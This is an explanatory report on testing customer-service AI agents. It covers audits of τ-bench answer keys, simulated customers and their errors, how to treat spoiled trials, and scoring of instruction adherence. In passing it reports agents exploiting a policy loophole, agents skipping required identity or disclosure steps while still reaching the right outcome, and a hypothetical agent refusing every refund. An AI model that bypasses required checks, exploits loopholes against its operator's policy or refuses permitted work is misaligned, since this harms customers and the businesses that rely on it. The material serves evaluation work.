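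Cuadron and colleagues also counted how far each trial differed from a successful reference trial in its number of state-changing calls, such as cancellations, and in its number of lookups. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline cases, each additional mismatch in state-changing calls was associated with 96% lower odds of success, compared with 19% for lookups. The benchmark's design explains part of this gap, because τ-bench judges success by the database, which lookups can't change. The figures still suggest that a grader can safely ignore extra lookups in most trials.

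Some rules, however, such as the identity check or a ban on opening a stranger's order, govern the steps an agent takes. Some tests therefore check both the steps and the final state. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the telecom cases in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, as requiring both the correct tool calls and the right final state.

The shop can do the same less rigidly by checking the refunds table for the result and adding one small transcript check for each rule about order, such as "no refund call comes before a successful identity check". The agent can do everything else in its own way. Anthropic's sample refund test takes a similar approach and also limits the refund amount to $100.

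Neither approach settles what to do when an agent finds a better answer than the test case's author did. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench flight booking case after it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. Anthropic considers this a limitation of the test, but an airline might consider it a hole in its policy. The policy's owner has to decide which it is, and then either the test case or the policy needs to change.

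### Auditing the cases

Before the shop trusts a case, two people who know the refund rules should read it separately and decide what the agent ought to do. Anthropic defines a good case as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the two readers disagree, the policy may be unclear. For example, "Refunds within 30 days" could mean 30 days from the order or from the delivery. The difference doesn't affect Mara's case, but it would decide one in which she ordered the kettle 35 days ago and received it 28 days ago.

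Even a careful correction can be open to dispute. In one airline case, the customer says somebody approved the cancellation by phone. In the original answer, the agent looks up the booking and leaves it alone. Cuadron and colleagues changed the answer so that the agent cancels it. A customer with no right to cancel could make the same claim, so many airlines would probably prefer the original answer.

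Next, somebody runs the reference solution through the harness, with a script making the tool calls in place of the agent. Every grader should pass it. Running a few wrong solutions is also useful. A script should fail case 17 if it does nothing, refunds the toaster, or pays Mara before checking who she is. If any of these scripts passes, the graders are missing an error they should catch.

The third step is to run the agent several times and read the transcripts of cases that it never passes. Anthropic says that when a leading model scores 0% over many trials, such as 100, the case is usually broken. Five trials are much weaker evidence, because a case that the agent passes half the time still has a (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, chance of failing all five. The shop has 100 such cases, so it should expect about three of them to show no passes by chance. Those cases need more trials before anyone rewrites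 them.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited τ-bench's airline cases for two warning signs: a pass rate below 5% across all agents combined, and more capable agents failing more often than weaker ones. The second sign is helpful because a stronger model may fail because it follows the policy that the answer key contradicts.

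In their procedure, the reviewer first checks whether the agent in each failed trial clearly broke the written policy, and then whether it ignored what the customer asked for. If it did either, the failure counts as the agent's. Otherwise the reviewer looks for a fault in the test case: an expected answer that conflicts with the policy or with what the tools returned, or an instruction with more than one reasonable reading.

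Language models can help find suspicious test cases, but they flag too many. Kirgis and colleagues manually reviewed 50 cases and found 25 faulty. GPT-5 flagged 35 cases, including 23 of those 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24. The manual review came after a first automated pass, so the human and model judgments weren't fully independent. The models seem good enough to draw up a shortlist for a human to review.

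Reading only the failed transcripts misses some errors in the answer key. If the key lists cancelling a flight as the right action when the policy forbids it, an agent passes by breaking the policy. The shop should also read some passing transcripts, especially for cases that test refusals.

### Half of the airline cases

τ-bench was widely used before anyone published a full audit, and the audits found many faults. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard that Princeton maintains, 24 of the 50 airline cases have known defects. Kirgis and colleagues, who discovered the earlier audit by Cuadron and colleagues only after finishing their own, put the number at 25. The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 cases. They both flagged 20, while five appeared only in the newer audit and four only in the older one. Two reviewers who each flagged half the cases at random would agree on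 about 25, so this is good agreement, but it also means that experts can differ over individual cases.

Of the 25 faulty cases, nine had an expected answer that contradicted the policy. In one, the agent was supposed to send a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, some of which led the simulated customer to ask for the wrong thing. The remaining eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading. For example, one tool for upgrading a cabin changed only the price, and in some cases the agent was supposed to cancel flights whose dates had passed.

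Cuadron and colleagues found similar errors in the retail cases. One expected answer exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. They also judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. In one example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the benchmark accepts only one. Missing detail is a broader category than a wrong answer key, because an agent may guess the right card.

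Princeton publishes a second leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out the 24 defective cases. The highest accuracy is 58.8% on the full set and 83.1% on the clean one. The average across each board's 13 entries is 44% on the full set and 62% on the clean one. Each board ranks its agents separately, so the same row may show different agents on the two boards.

Kirgis and colleagues calculated pass^5 (success in all five trials) for the same 13 agents before and after excluding the cases they had flagged. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was likely anyway, because they had begun by searching for cases with very low pass rates, and excluding such cases raises the average.

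Cuadron and colleagues kept all the cases and repaired them, then tested three models on the original and repaired versions. Each figure in this table is the average pass rate over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, repaired | Retail, original | Retail, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
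| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 came last of the three models on the original airline cases but first on the repaired ones, where its score was 33.6 percentage points higher. A company choosing a model from the original scores could have rejected the one that did best on the corrected cases. Besides fixing wrong answers, the repairs gave the simulated customers fuller instructions, which may have made some conversations easier, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the faulty answer keys.

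### Repairs and rescored agents

In 2026, Sierra incorporated many of these corrections into τ³-bench. In the notes in its *τ-Bench* code repository, Sierra counts more than 75 fixes and credits the analysis by Cuadron and colleagues. Sierra removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, changed constraints that no agent could satisfy and added instructions for cases where a customer's first choice isn't possible. Other fixes came from users of the benchmark, including Anthropic, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement. Anyone quoting a τ-bench score should therefore say which version it comes from.

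To reduce the amount of writing by hand, Sierra built a generator for τ²-bench that assembles test cases from small actions such as "toggle mobile data", each of which measurably changes the simulated environment. The program can derive the expected state from the actions it combined, so a wrong answer key is less likely. The method suits phone line faults better than refund disputes, where the hard part is often deciding what the policy means.

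Tests outside customer service have similar faults. Terminal-Bench (2026), which tests agents on work at a computer's command line, corrected 28 of its 89 tasks in May 2026. Nine depended on something online that had since changed, and eight gave at least one valid solution too little time or computing power to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. For example, one task asked for a query in one database language while the tests expected another. After the repairs, at least one agent had solved every task.

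The largest correction involves CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some tasks were ambiguous, and that others involved randomness, so their results couldn't be matched exactly. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive scaffold (the software that runs the model's loop and gives it tools).

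The grader accounts for only part of the 53-point rise. Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict grading of numbers led to an underestimate of 17%, which suggests that much of the rise came from the new scaffold and the other changes. The new scaffold changed the agent itself, whereas a grading fix changes only the scores for work the agent has already done.

The shop can also use that distinction to decide what to do after it corrects a case. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether users need to run their agents again, regrade their existing results, or do nothing. If the shop's grader rejected "38 euros" and now accepts it, the shop can regrade Mara's stored transcripts. If the shop changes her starting records or the wording of her request, the old trials belong to a different test, so the shop has to run all five again.

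## Simulating the customer over several turns

Case 17 lists what Mara wants and knows, but the harness still has to supply her messages. It can send one message and stop, insert a recorded conversation, or have a language model play her.

### One message, a recorded history or a simulator

Testing with a single message takes the least work, because each trial needs only one reply from the agent. Every trial also starts from exactly the same words. Salesforce describes its earlier turn-by-turn testing as one utterance, one response and one evaluation. Mara's four-column row has the same limit, so the test ends before the conversation reaches the refund.

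A fixed history starts the agent partway through a conversation. The harness supplies earlier messages from both sides and a new customer message, and a grader scores the agent's next reply. Salesforce (2025) shows how to load such histories into its Testing Center from a file and recommends them for checking that an agent still works after a change. The shop could supply a history in which Mara has already given her order number, then test whether the agent asks for it again. This takes little more effort than testing a single message, but the agent has to continue from replies it didn't write. If the new version would never have brought the conversation to that point, its next reply is weak evidence of how it would serve Mara.

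Replaying all of Mara's recorded messages against a new agent is worse. Suppose the old agent asked for her postcode and then offered a replacement, so her recorded replies are a postcode and "No, I want my money back". The new agent offers the replacement first and gets a postcode in reply, then asks for the postcode and gets "No, I want my money back". A good agent could fail this test. As Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a recording doesn't determine the right customer reply once the agent acts differently.

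A user simulator avoids the problem by writing each reply in response to the agent's latest message, but it adds to the cost. When Sierra ran τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 as both agent and customer, each conversation cost about $0.086 for the agent and $0.059 for the simulated customer. At those prices, the shop's 1,000 trials would cost $145, including $59 for the simulated customers. The simulator's mistakes are a bigger drawback, because they will cause some trials to fail.

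### Thinkingbox's rules for the customer

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) gives the complete rules for the simulator in Thinkingbox, a test environment Microsoft released in August 2026. It has 507 cases from retail, travel, insurance and internal support. Each case has a fixed opening request, which the harness sends word for word, and a private context with the facts the customer may reveal. The opening can leave out some of these facts so that the agent has to ask for them.

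For each later turn, the harness calls a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, once to simulate the customer. The model receives the private context, the conversation so far and the agent's latest message. The harness removes the agent's tool calls, tool results and reasoning, so the model sees only what a customer would see. It has no tools and can't access the database or the grading criteria.

The simulator follows the same instructions in every case. If the agent asked Mara for her order number and postcode, the simulator would copy both exactly from the context. It wouldn't add that she doesn't want a replacement, because it may answer only what the agent has asked. If the agent asked for her postcode and the kettle's serial number, the simulator would give the postcode and ask one question about the serial number, which isn't in the context. If the agent asked only for the serial number, it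 would reply "I don't know". It also refuses to do the agent's work, such as drafting text. Once the agent has resolved the request and has no more questions, the simulator writes "Thanks, that solves it."

The trial continues after that message until the agent ends it by writing a completion marker or calling a tool, or until the harness cuts the conversation off after ten simulated replies. In τ-bench, the simulator decides when to stop. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), it stops only when the goal in its instruction is satisfied, so the customer can't give up on a purchase or refund because it seems like too much trouble.

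Thinkingbox's simulated customer is also deliberately cooperative. It isn't designed to misremember facts, change its goal or lose patience. Li and colleagues use the same simulator for every agent to make comparisons fair, and they acknowledge that the pass rates describe performance with a cooperative customer.

A simulator may not follow its instructions, so Li and colleagues also audited its replies. Two language models checked 19,390 simulated replies for contradictions and for unsupported claims that could affect what the agent should do. They flagged 6.3% of the replies. The flagged replies came from 895 of the 15,000 sampled conversations (6%), although 5,843 of the 15,000 had no simulated reply after the opening. Two people then reviewed 60 flagged replies and 60 that had passed. They agreed with every pass but confirmed only about half of the flags. The real error rate may be lower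 than 6.3%, though a sample of 60 can't rule out missed errors among the 18,106 replies that passed.

The error rate also varied with the agent. The models flagged 0.4% of the simulator's replies to Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% of its replies to GPT-5.2. The reviewers didn't check these figures for each agent, but the difference suggests that an agent's questions can make the simulator more likely to invent something.

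### A customer who also has tools

Mara only has to answer questions, but a customer whose mobile data has stopped working also has to check and change settings. Sierra designed τ²-bench's telecom cases around this. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 tools for a mock phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the simulator calls a tool and reports the result in its own words. The agent might then ask the customer to turn on mobile data, or it might enable roaming itself in the company's system, which affects what the phone shows next. At the end, code checks whether the problem is fixed.

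To measure how much the conversation adds to the difficulty, Sierra also tested the agent without a customer, giving it a written description of the problem and control of all the tools. Having to guide a customer instead lowered the pass rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini.

Two annotators read each conversation in a sample and looked for mistakes by the simulator. They counted a mistake as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the case.

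| Domain | Conversations | With any simulator error | With a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 50 | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 50 | 16% | 6% |

If the airline sample is typical, even a perfect agent could pass only about 87% of trials. Sierra attributes the lower telecom rate to the tighter constraints on the customer. A simulated airline passenger works from a written description and may misread it or make something up. The telecom customer can look up whether airplane mode is on and can do only what the phone's tools allow.

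That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the telecom cases also involve different requests. Sierra had not yet tried customer tools in the airline and retail cases. The samples are also small. The drop in critical errors from six in retail to three in telecom could easily be chance, though the drop from 20 errors of any kind to eight is harder to dismiss. The shop could test the idea with little work by giving the simulated Mara a tool that opens her order confirmation, so that she reads the order number from a record.

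Another option is to check each customer reply before the agent sees it. *EgoBench* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write the reply and another to check that it stays in role, follows the instructions, resists misleading suggestions and corrects contradictions. Rejected replies go back for rewriting. This raised the share of conversations without an error from 89.4% to 97.7% with one model and from 94.0% to 96.8% with another. The scoring used the same four criteria as the checking, so some of the improvement may come from writing replies that suit the test. The checks also make each turn slower and more expensive.

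### Personas

A persona is a description of the customer's character that test designers add to the simulator's prompt. In τ²-bench, one persona is a patient 41-year-old office administrator who confirms each step. Another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing and interrupts with anxious questions. Agents tended to do better with the administrator than with the librarian. With no persona, they generally did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse, so a prompt without a persona doesn't necessarily produce an easy customer.

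Test designers can also vary traits systematically. In *From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, Zhang, Ling and colleagues generate personas from business data, with seven adjustable personality traits and ten adversarial types. For the shop, a few personas that match its support logs would probably be more useful than many invented ones.

The simulator also has to stay in character. *VitaBench* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025), a benchmark of food delivery, in-store and travel requests, tested this. Annotators checked 100 conversations for departures from the instructions and the user's profile, invented facts and irrelevant replies, and gave an average score of 9.48 out of 10. In another 100 conversations covering five personality types, the simulator scored 9.34 for matching its persona. Cooperative characters were the most consistent, and scattered ones were harder to control.

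A simulator with high average scores can still spoil some trials. The same team examined 76 criteria that Claude Opus 4.1 had failed and attributed 9.2% of the failures to the simulator. The two scores also measure only whether the simulator kept to its description, which it can do without behaving like a real customer.

### Simulated and real customers

In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* still described direct comparisons between simulated and human users as scarce. Two larger studies in 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulator with people and kept the agent the same.

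*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in all 165 τ-bench cases, with three people per case. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Most general-purpose models simulated customers who were easier to serve, and the agent's success rate reached 77.8% with some of them. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to simulate people or human-like behaviour than it did with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' difficulty following complex role-playing instructions.

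People wrote shorter and less polite messages than the simulators did. About 29% of human turns were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. Simulators also tended to give details before the agent asked for them, and they complained less. A real customer like Mara might write "kettle broken, want refund" and leave the agent to ask for the rest. If the simulator's first message includes her order number, email address and postcode, the test can't show whether the agent would have asked for them.

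Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. They first showed that the choice of simulator affects the agent's pass rate. With GPT-4o as the agent, the pass rate on τ-bench's retail cases was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

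For the comparison with people, they picked 18 retail cases, three for each possible score in five simulated runs, from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50% by design. With US participants, the agent averaged 45.2%, which looks close. But on the cases it had always failed in simulation it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and on those it had passed 60% of the time it managed only 39.0%. To stop such differences from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues calculated

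calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For US participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points. Part of it would appear even with a perfect simulator, because a case that fails five times in a row may simply have been unlucky and do better in later runs.

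The error differed between groups of people. The table gives the results for participants aged 18 to 34, starting with the group the simulator represented best.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Success rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

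The simulator represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian participants worst. Across all ages, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 participants in that age group spoke the African American dialect. Success rates didn't differ by a statistically significant amount between countries. A shop that tests only with a simulator could miss that its agent serves some customers much worse than others.

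The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with the simulator. The human customers misunderstood the task or followed only part of it. Some of this may be because the participants in both studies were playing a role. A customer who is really owed €38 might read the agent's questions more carefully, or give up sooner.

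Attempts to fix these problems with better prompts have had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the gap for some of the worst-represented groups. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a persona prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 cases. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index, and their measure of calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

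A simulator that resembles people more closely doesn't always predict their results better. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), people had a success rate of 61%, and for one of the three models tested, the version with no added user description came closest to that rate. Tests of simulators can also miss faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten kinds of fault in simulators for agents that produce apps, documents and similar work. Four existing evaluation methods each detected at most six kinds, and all four missed a simulated user who favoured one agent. Some of the methods' combined scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work.

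For the shop, this means checking the pass rate against results from real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard cases. If version 42 beats version 41 with the simulator but not with people, the shop shouldn't rely on the simulated result. It also shouldn't use the simulator to judge how satisfied Mara was, because in that study GPT-5.1 rated the agent's conversations more favourably than the people who took part in them did.

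### When the simulator spoils a trial

Suppose the simulator spoils 6% of the shop's 1,000 trials, or 60, by making a mistake that leaves the agent unable to succeed. For example, it gives the wrong postcode for Mara, and the agent correctly refuses to pay. If the mistakes fall evenly across the cases, the agent passes 705 of the 940 sound trials.

Counting the spoiled trials as failures gives 705/1,000, or 70.5%. Excluding them gives 705/940, or 75%. If the shop reruns them until it has 1,000 sound trials, it can expect 750 passes, also 75%. This takes about 64 extra trials, because the simulator spoils some of the reruns too.

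Long conversations give the simulator more chances to go wrong, so its mistakes may not be spread evenly across cases. The second column below gives the figures if all 60 mistakes occur in the 100 cases the agent passes half the time. Like the rest of the example, the figures are invented.

| Treatment of spoiled trials | Errors spread evenly | Errors only in the unsteady cases |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 70.5% | 72.0% |
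| Exclude, then pool all remaining trials | 75.0% | 76.6% |
| Exclude, then average over cases | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Rerun | 75.0% | 75.0% |

Pooling gives 76.6% because the exclusions remove trials only from the harder cases, which gives the easy ones more weight. Averaging within each case and then across cases avoids this, as long as every case has at least one trial left.

The shop has to decide how to treat spoiled trials before it sees the results. If it counted them as failures for version 41 and excluded them for version 42, the pass rate would rise by 4.5 percentage points even if the two agents were identical. Looking for simulator errors only in failed trials can also inflate the pass rate. Suppose 60 trials contain a simulator error that doesn't affect the result, and 45 of them pass. Excluding only the 15 failures would raise the pass rate from 75% to 750/985, or 76.1%. Reviewers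 should therefore check passing trials too, preferably without knowing which ones passed.

Rerunning suits the shop best because it wants five sound trials of every case. If it counted spoiled trials as failures, a case that the agent always handles correctly would have only a 73% chance (0.94⁵) of passing all five. About 27 of the 100 steady cases would then look unreliable because of the simulator.

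But the shop shouldn't rerun a trial just because the conversation went badly. If the agent asks a confusing question and Mara misunderstands it, the failure may be the agent's fault. The rule should cover only replies that contradict the brief or invent a fact that matters, and it should limit the number of reruns per trial. The shop should also keep the original transcripts and report how many trials it replaced for each version. If that number jumps from 60 to 200 after a change to the agent, the new version may be asking questions that the brief doesn't cover, and somebody should read the conversations before trusting the pass rate.

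## Scoring whether the agent followed its instructions

Once the shop has replaced the spoiled trials, it has 1,000 valid transcripts to grade. The refunds table shows whether Mara got her money. The shop needs a separate score for whether the agent followed its instructions, because an agent can refund her while breaking them, or follow them and still fail to refund her.

### A correct refund without an identity check

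Case 17 could end in any of these four ways.

| | The agent kept every instruction that applied | The agent broke at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Request handled correctly | It verifies Mara's identity, refunds €38 and tells her the amount. | It refunds €38 and tells her the amount, but never verifies her identity. |
| Request not handled correctly | It verifies Mara's identity, then passes her to a colleague although it could have issued the refund itself. | It skips the identity check and refunds the toaster. |

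The skipped identity check is easy to overlook because the refund was correct, Mara is satisfied and the records are right. But if the agent skips the check again, someone else could use her order number to get a refund.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents reach the correct outcome in regulated work without following the required process. Seven models each attempted 120 customer-service tasks in fields such as banking and insurance. In one kind of task, a customer tells the bank about a wrong transaction. If the bank also wants the report in writing, US rules require it to tell the customer so at that point and give the address. An agent can file the dispute correctly without giving this notice. Agents reached the correct outcome in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but they both reached it and passed every process check in only 13.8% of runs. The other 55.5% had the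 correct outcome but failed at least one process check. The paper calls these runs false-passes because a test of the outcome alone would have accepted them.

The size of that gap depends on which rules count and how strictly they are applied. A single failed finding, however minor, fails the whole run. In 329 of the 466 false passes, only the LLM judge found a failure. In a variant where the agent submitted the customer's case itself, GPT-5.4 passed both checks in 0.8% of runs. This rose to 18.3% when Yu and colleagues removed the checks specific to that variant. A company's own agent may fail at a different rate, but the company's outcome checks will probably miss some failures.

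*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found a similar gap in τ-bench, whose reward depends on the final database and a few required pieces of information. In the retail cases, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of trials, Mistral-Large-3 in 68% and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%. When the agent also had to follow a clean procedure, the rates fell to 58% for GPT-5, 16% for Mistral and 27% for Kimi, which put Kimi ahead of Mistral. A clean procedure required more than complying with the policy. The agent also had to report data accurately, respect the customer's stated preferences and answer every question. When only the actions' compliance with the policy was scored, GPT-5 got 91%, Kimi 73% and Mistral 50%.

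Agents can also follow the rules and still fail the task. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes 165 tasks that forbid particular actions or changes to records. Across 2,640 trials of these tasks, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. In 644 trials, the agent did nothing forbidden but failed another requirement. Compliance may look so much better here than in CXBench partly because an agent can respect a prohibition by doing nothing, whereas many CXBench rules require it to tell the customer something.

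### From a page of instructions to a list of rules

To turn instruction adherence into a number, the shop has to decide what counts as one instruction. Suppose its agent's instructions include this invented passage:

> Verify the customer's identity before issuing a refund, and tell them the amount. Keep replies under 80 words. Never promise a delivery date. If a customer says a product injured them, pass them to a human immediately.

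The opening sentence contains two rules, since an agent can keep one and break the other. Each rule gets its own row.

| Rule | Applies when | Priority | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity before a refund | The agent calls the refund tool | Above any customer request | Code looks for an earlier, successful identity check |
| State the amount | A refund succeeds | Above the word limit | Code looks for the amount in a later message |
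| Keep replies under 80 words | The agent writes a reply | Lowest | Code counts the words |
| Never promise a delivery date | Always | Above any customer request | An LLM judge reads the agent's messages |
| Pass the customer to a human | The customer reports an injury | Highest | An LLM judge finds the report, then code checks the agent's next action |

Yu and colleagues keep a similar record, called a rule card, which also cites the regulation behind the rule and describes the evidence a grader should find in the transcript. They condensed 55 legal obligations into 53 cards, and three senior software engineers reviewed the translation of each obligation into a check.

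Rules about tools are easy to miss when splitting a long document into individual rules. *PROBE* (2026) lists what they can govern: which tool the agent may call, with which arguments, after which confirmations, in which database states and with which disclosures. The details of a single rule may also be scattered across the document. For *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) extracted 8,415 rules from 707 long prompts for 50 real agents. They split each prompt into blocks and had a language model extract the rules from each block. Another pass completed the rules whose details were in different blocks, and human annotators checked the results.

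The "applies when" column needs the most care. A condition can depend on the customer's message or on the agent's own behaviour, such as a formatting rule that matters only if the agent uses that format. Some rules cover only one part of a reply, and *IFHierBench* (2026) uses 600 prompts to test rules nested this way, up to three levels deep.

A condition can also depend on a fact that the agent can't see. Wu and Gong (2026) built test cases around this problem in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. In the shop's case, the fact could be a fraud team's block on Mara's card that none of the agent's tools show. Paying her would violate company policy, but the agent wouldn't have ignored any instruction it was able to follow. The shop should record that as a fault in its tools. If a lookup would have shown the block and the agent didn't run it, the failure is the agent's. Deciding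 which it was requires looking at the trial itself. When Wu and Gong reviewed 600 transcripts by hand, they changed 32 (5.3%) of the labels they had assigned to the cases in advance.

When two rules conflict, the grader enforces the one with higher priority. If Mara asks for one-word answers, the agent should still tell her the amount. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) includes harder conflicts in its tests of office agents. In one task, the person who wrote a company's procedure amends it by email, and the prompt tells the agent that her email takes precedence. In another, a vice-president orders a dismissal that only two other named people may authorise. The agent should follow the amendment but not carry out the dismissal, so it would fail one of the tasks if it always obeyed the latest message or always followed the handbook.

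Code is well suited to checking rules about order, amounts and tools because it gives the same result every time. Rules about meaning need a judge, for example to decide whether "it should be with you by Friday" is a promise. The judge's question should be narrow. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge*, a test of conversations with several turns, gives each case one yes-or-no question, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. Judges' answers to these questions matched the verdicts of experienced human raters 93% of the time, compared with 36% for judges that received only the whole conversation. The shop should therefore ask the judge whether a message promises a delivery date, not whether the agent followed its instructions. The judge will still make some mistakes, which the shop has to measure separately.

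### Which conversations count

For every rule and every trial, the graders now record one of three results: kept, broken or not applicable. Adherence to a single rule is then

adherence = (trials in which the rule applied and the agent kept it) / (trials in which the rule applied)

In three of the shop's 200 cases, the simulated customer's brief includes a cut from a broken product. These cases produce 15 trials, but the customer doesn't mention the injury in three of them, so the injury rule applies in 12. The agent passes the customer to a human in six of those and continues with the refund in the other six, so its adherence is 6/12, or 50%. If the shop divided by all 1,000 conversations and counted the 988 where no injury was mentioned as compliant, it would report 99.4%.

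The 99.4% describes how rarely this rule causes trouble across the suite, but a manager who wants to know what happens to injured customers needs the 50%, along with the warning that it is a rough estimate from only 12 trials. The choice of denominator also affects published results. The 91.2% compliance figure in CRM-Agent-Bench covers only the tasks with prohibitions. Including the benchmark's other 390 tasks, which had no prohibitions to break, would have raised it to 97.4%.

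The same problem arises when the shop combines rules. Suppose it pools the injury rule with the ban on promising delivery dates, which applied in all 1,000 conversations and which the agent never broke. Dividing the rules kept by the rules that applied gives 1,006/1,012, or 99.4% again, while averaging the two rules' own rates gives 75%. The pooled figure hides the failures on the injury rule because the delivery rule applied far more often. The shop should therefore report each rule on its own line, with the number of applicable trials beside it.

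Counting only applicable trials also has weaknesses, because the agent's behaviour partly determines which rules apply. For example, an agent that refuses every refund can't break the rule about stating the refund amount, because that rule never applies. If the rule applies in 400 trials of version 42 but only 250 of version 43, testers should find out why before comparing the two versions' scores.

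This count also doesn't detect an agent that applies a rule when it shouldn't. An agent that transferred every customer to a human would score 100% on the injury rule. The shop can catch this by adding a separate rule that forbids a transfer unless one of the listed reasons applies.

### Ten rules at 95%

Scores for single rules don't reveal how many conversations were free of mistakes. Suppose that ten rules apply in every conversation and the agent keeps each of them 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, it keeps all ten in

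0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or about 60% of conversations. If the failures all fell in the same conversations, 95% would be clean. If no conversation contained more than one failure, only 50% would be.

Researchers have reported scores at both levels since IFEval, a test introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The paper defined instruction-level accuracy as the share of individual rules that a model follows, and prompt-level accuracy as the share of prompts in which it follows every rule. GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first measure and 76.9% on the second. These figures are close because an IFEval prompt contains only 1.5 rules on average.

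Qi and colleagues use the same two measures for AGENTIF. If sᵢⱼ is 1 when the model follows rule j of prompt i and 0 when it doesn't, Cᵢ is the number of rules in prompt i, and N is the number of prompts, then

rule success rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Σᵢ Cᵢ

prompt success rate = (1/N) × (number of prompts in which sᵢⱼ = 1 for every rule j)

One score is the share of rules the model followed, and the other is the share of prompts in which it followed every rule. Both leave out conditional rules whose condition didn't arise. The average prompt has 11.9 rules, so the two scores are far apart. OpenAI's o1-mini got 59.8% on the first and 26.9% on the second.

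Even 26.9% is far more than independent failures would produce, since 0.598 to the power of 11.9 is about 0.2%. Part of the gap exists because some prompts contain few rules and others have conditions that never arise, but the gap is large enough to suggest that failures cluster in the difficult prompts. The shop should therefore count its clean conversations rather than estimate their share by multiplying.

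A count of clean conversations penalizes an 81-word reply as much as a payment to a stranger. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their all-or-nothing score. In tests by Panavas and colleagues, whose tasks have 12.7 criteria on average, Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting met every criterion in 21.9% of trials. Allowing one missed criterion per trial raised its score to about 46%. They still prefer the strict score because the missed criterion is often an essential approval or hold. The shop could fail any trial in which the agent breaks a rule about money, identity or injuries, and report adherence to the word limit as a separate percentage.

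### HIGH, LOW and UNCERTAIN

Commercial testing tools tend to offer a single adherence score instead of a list of rules. Salesforce's *Use Test Results to Improve Your Agent* describes an instruction adherence test that rates how well a response follows the instructions of the subagent that handled the request. The result is HIGH, LOW or UNCERTAIN. Separate tests of the subagent, the actions and the outcome return only a pass or a fail. The shop can therefore look for trials that passed the outcome test but got LOW for adherence.

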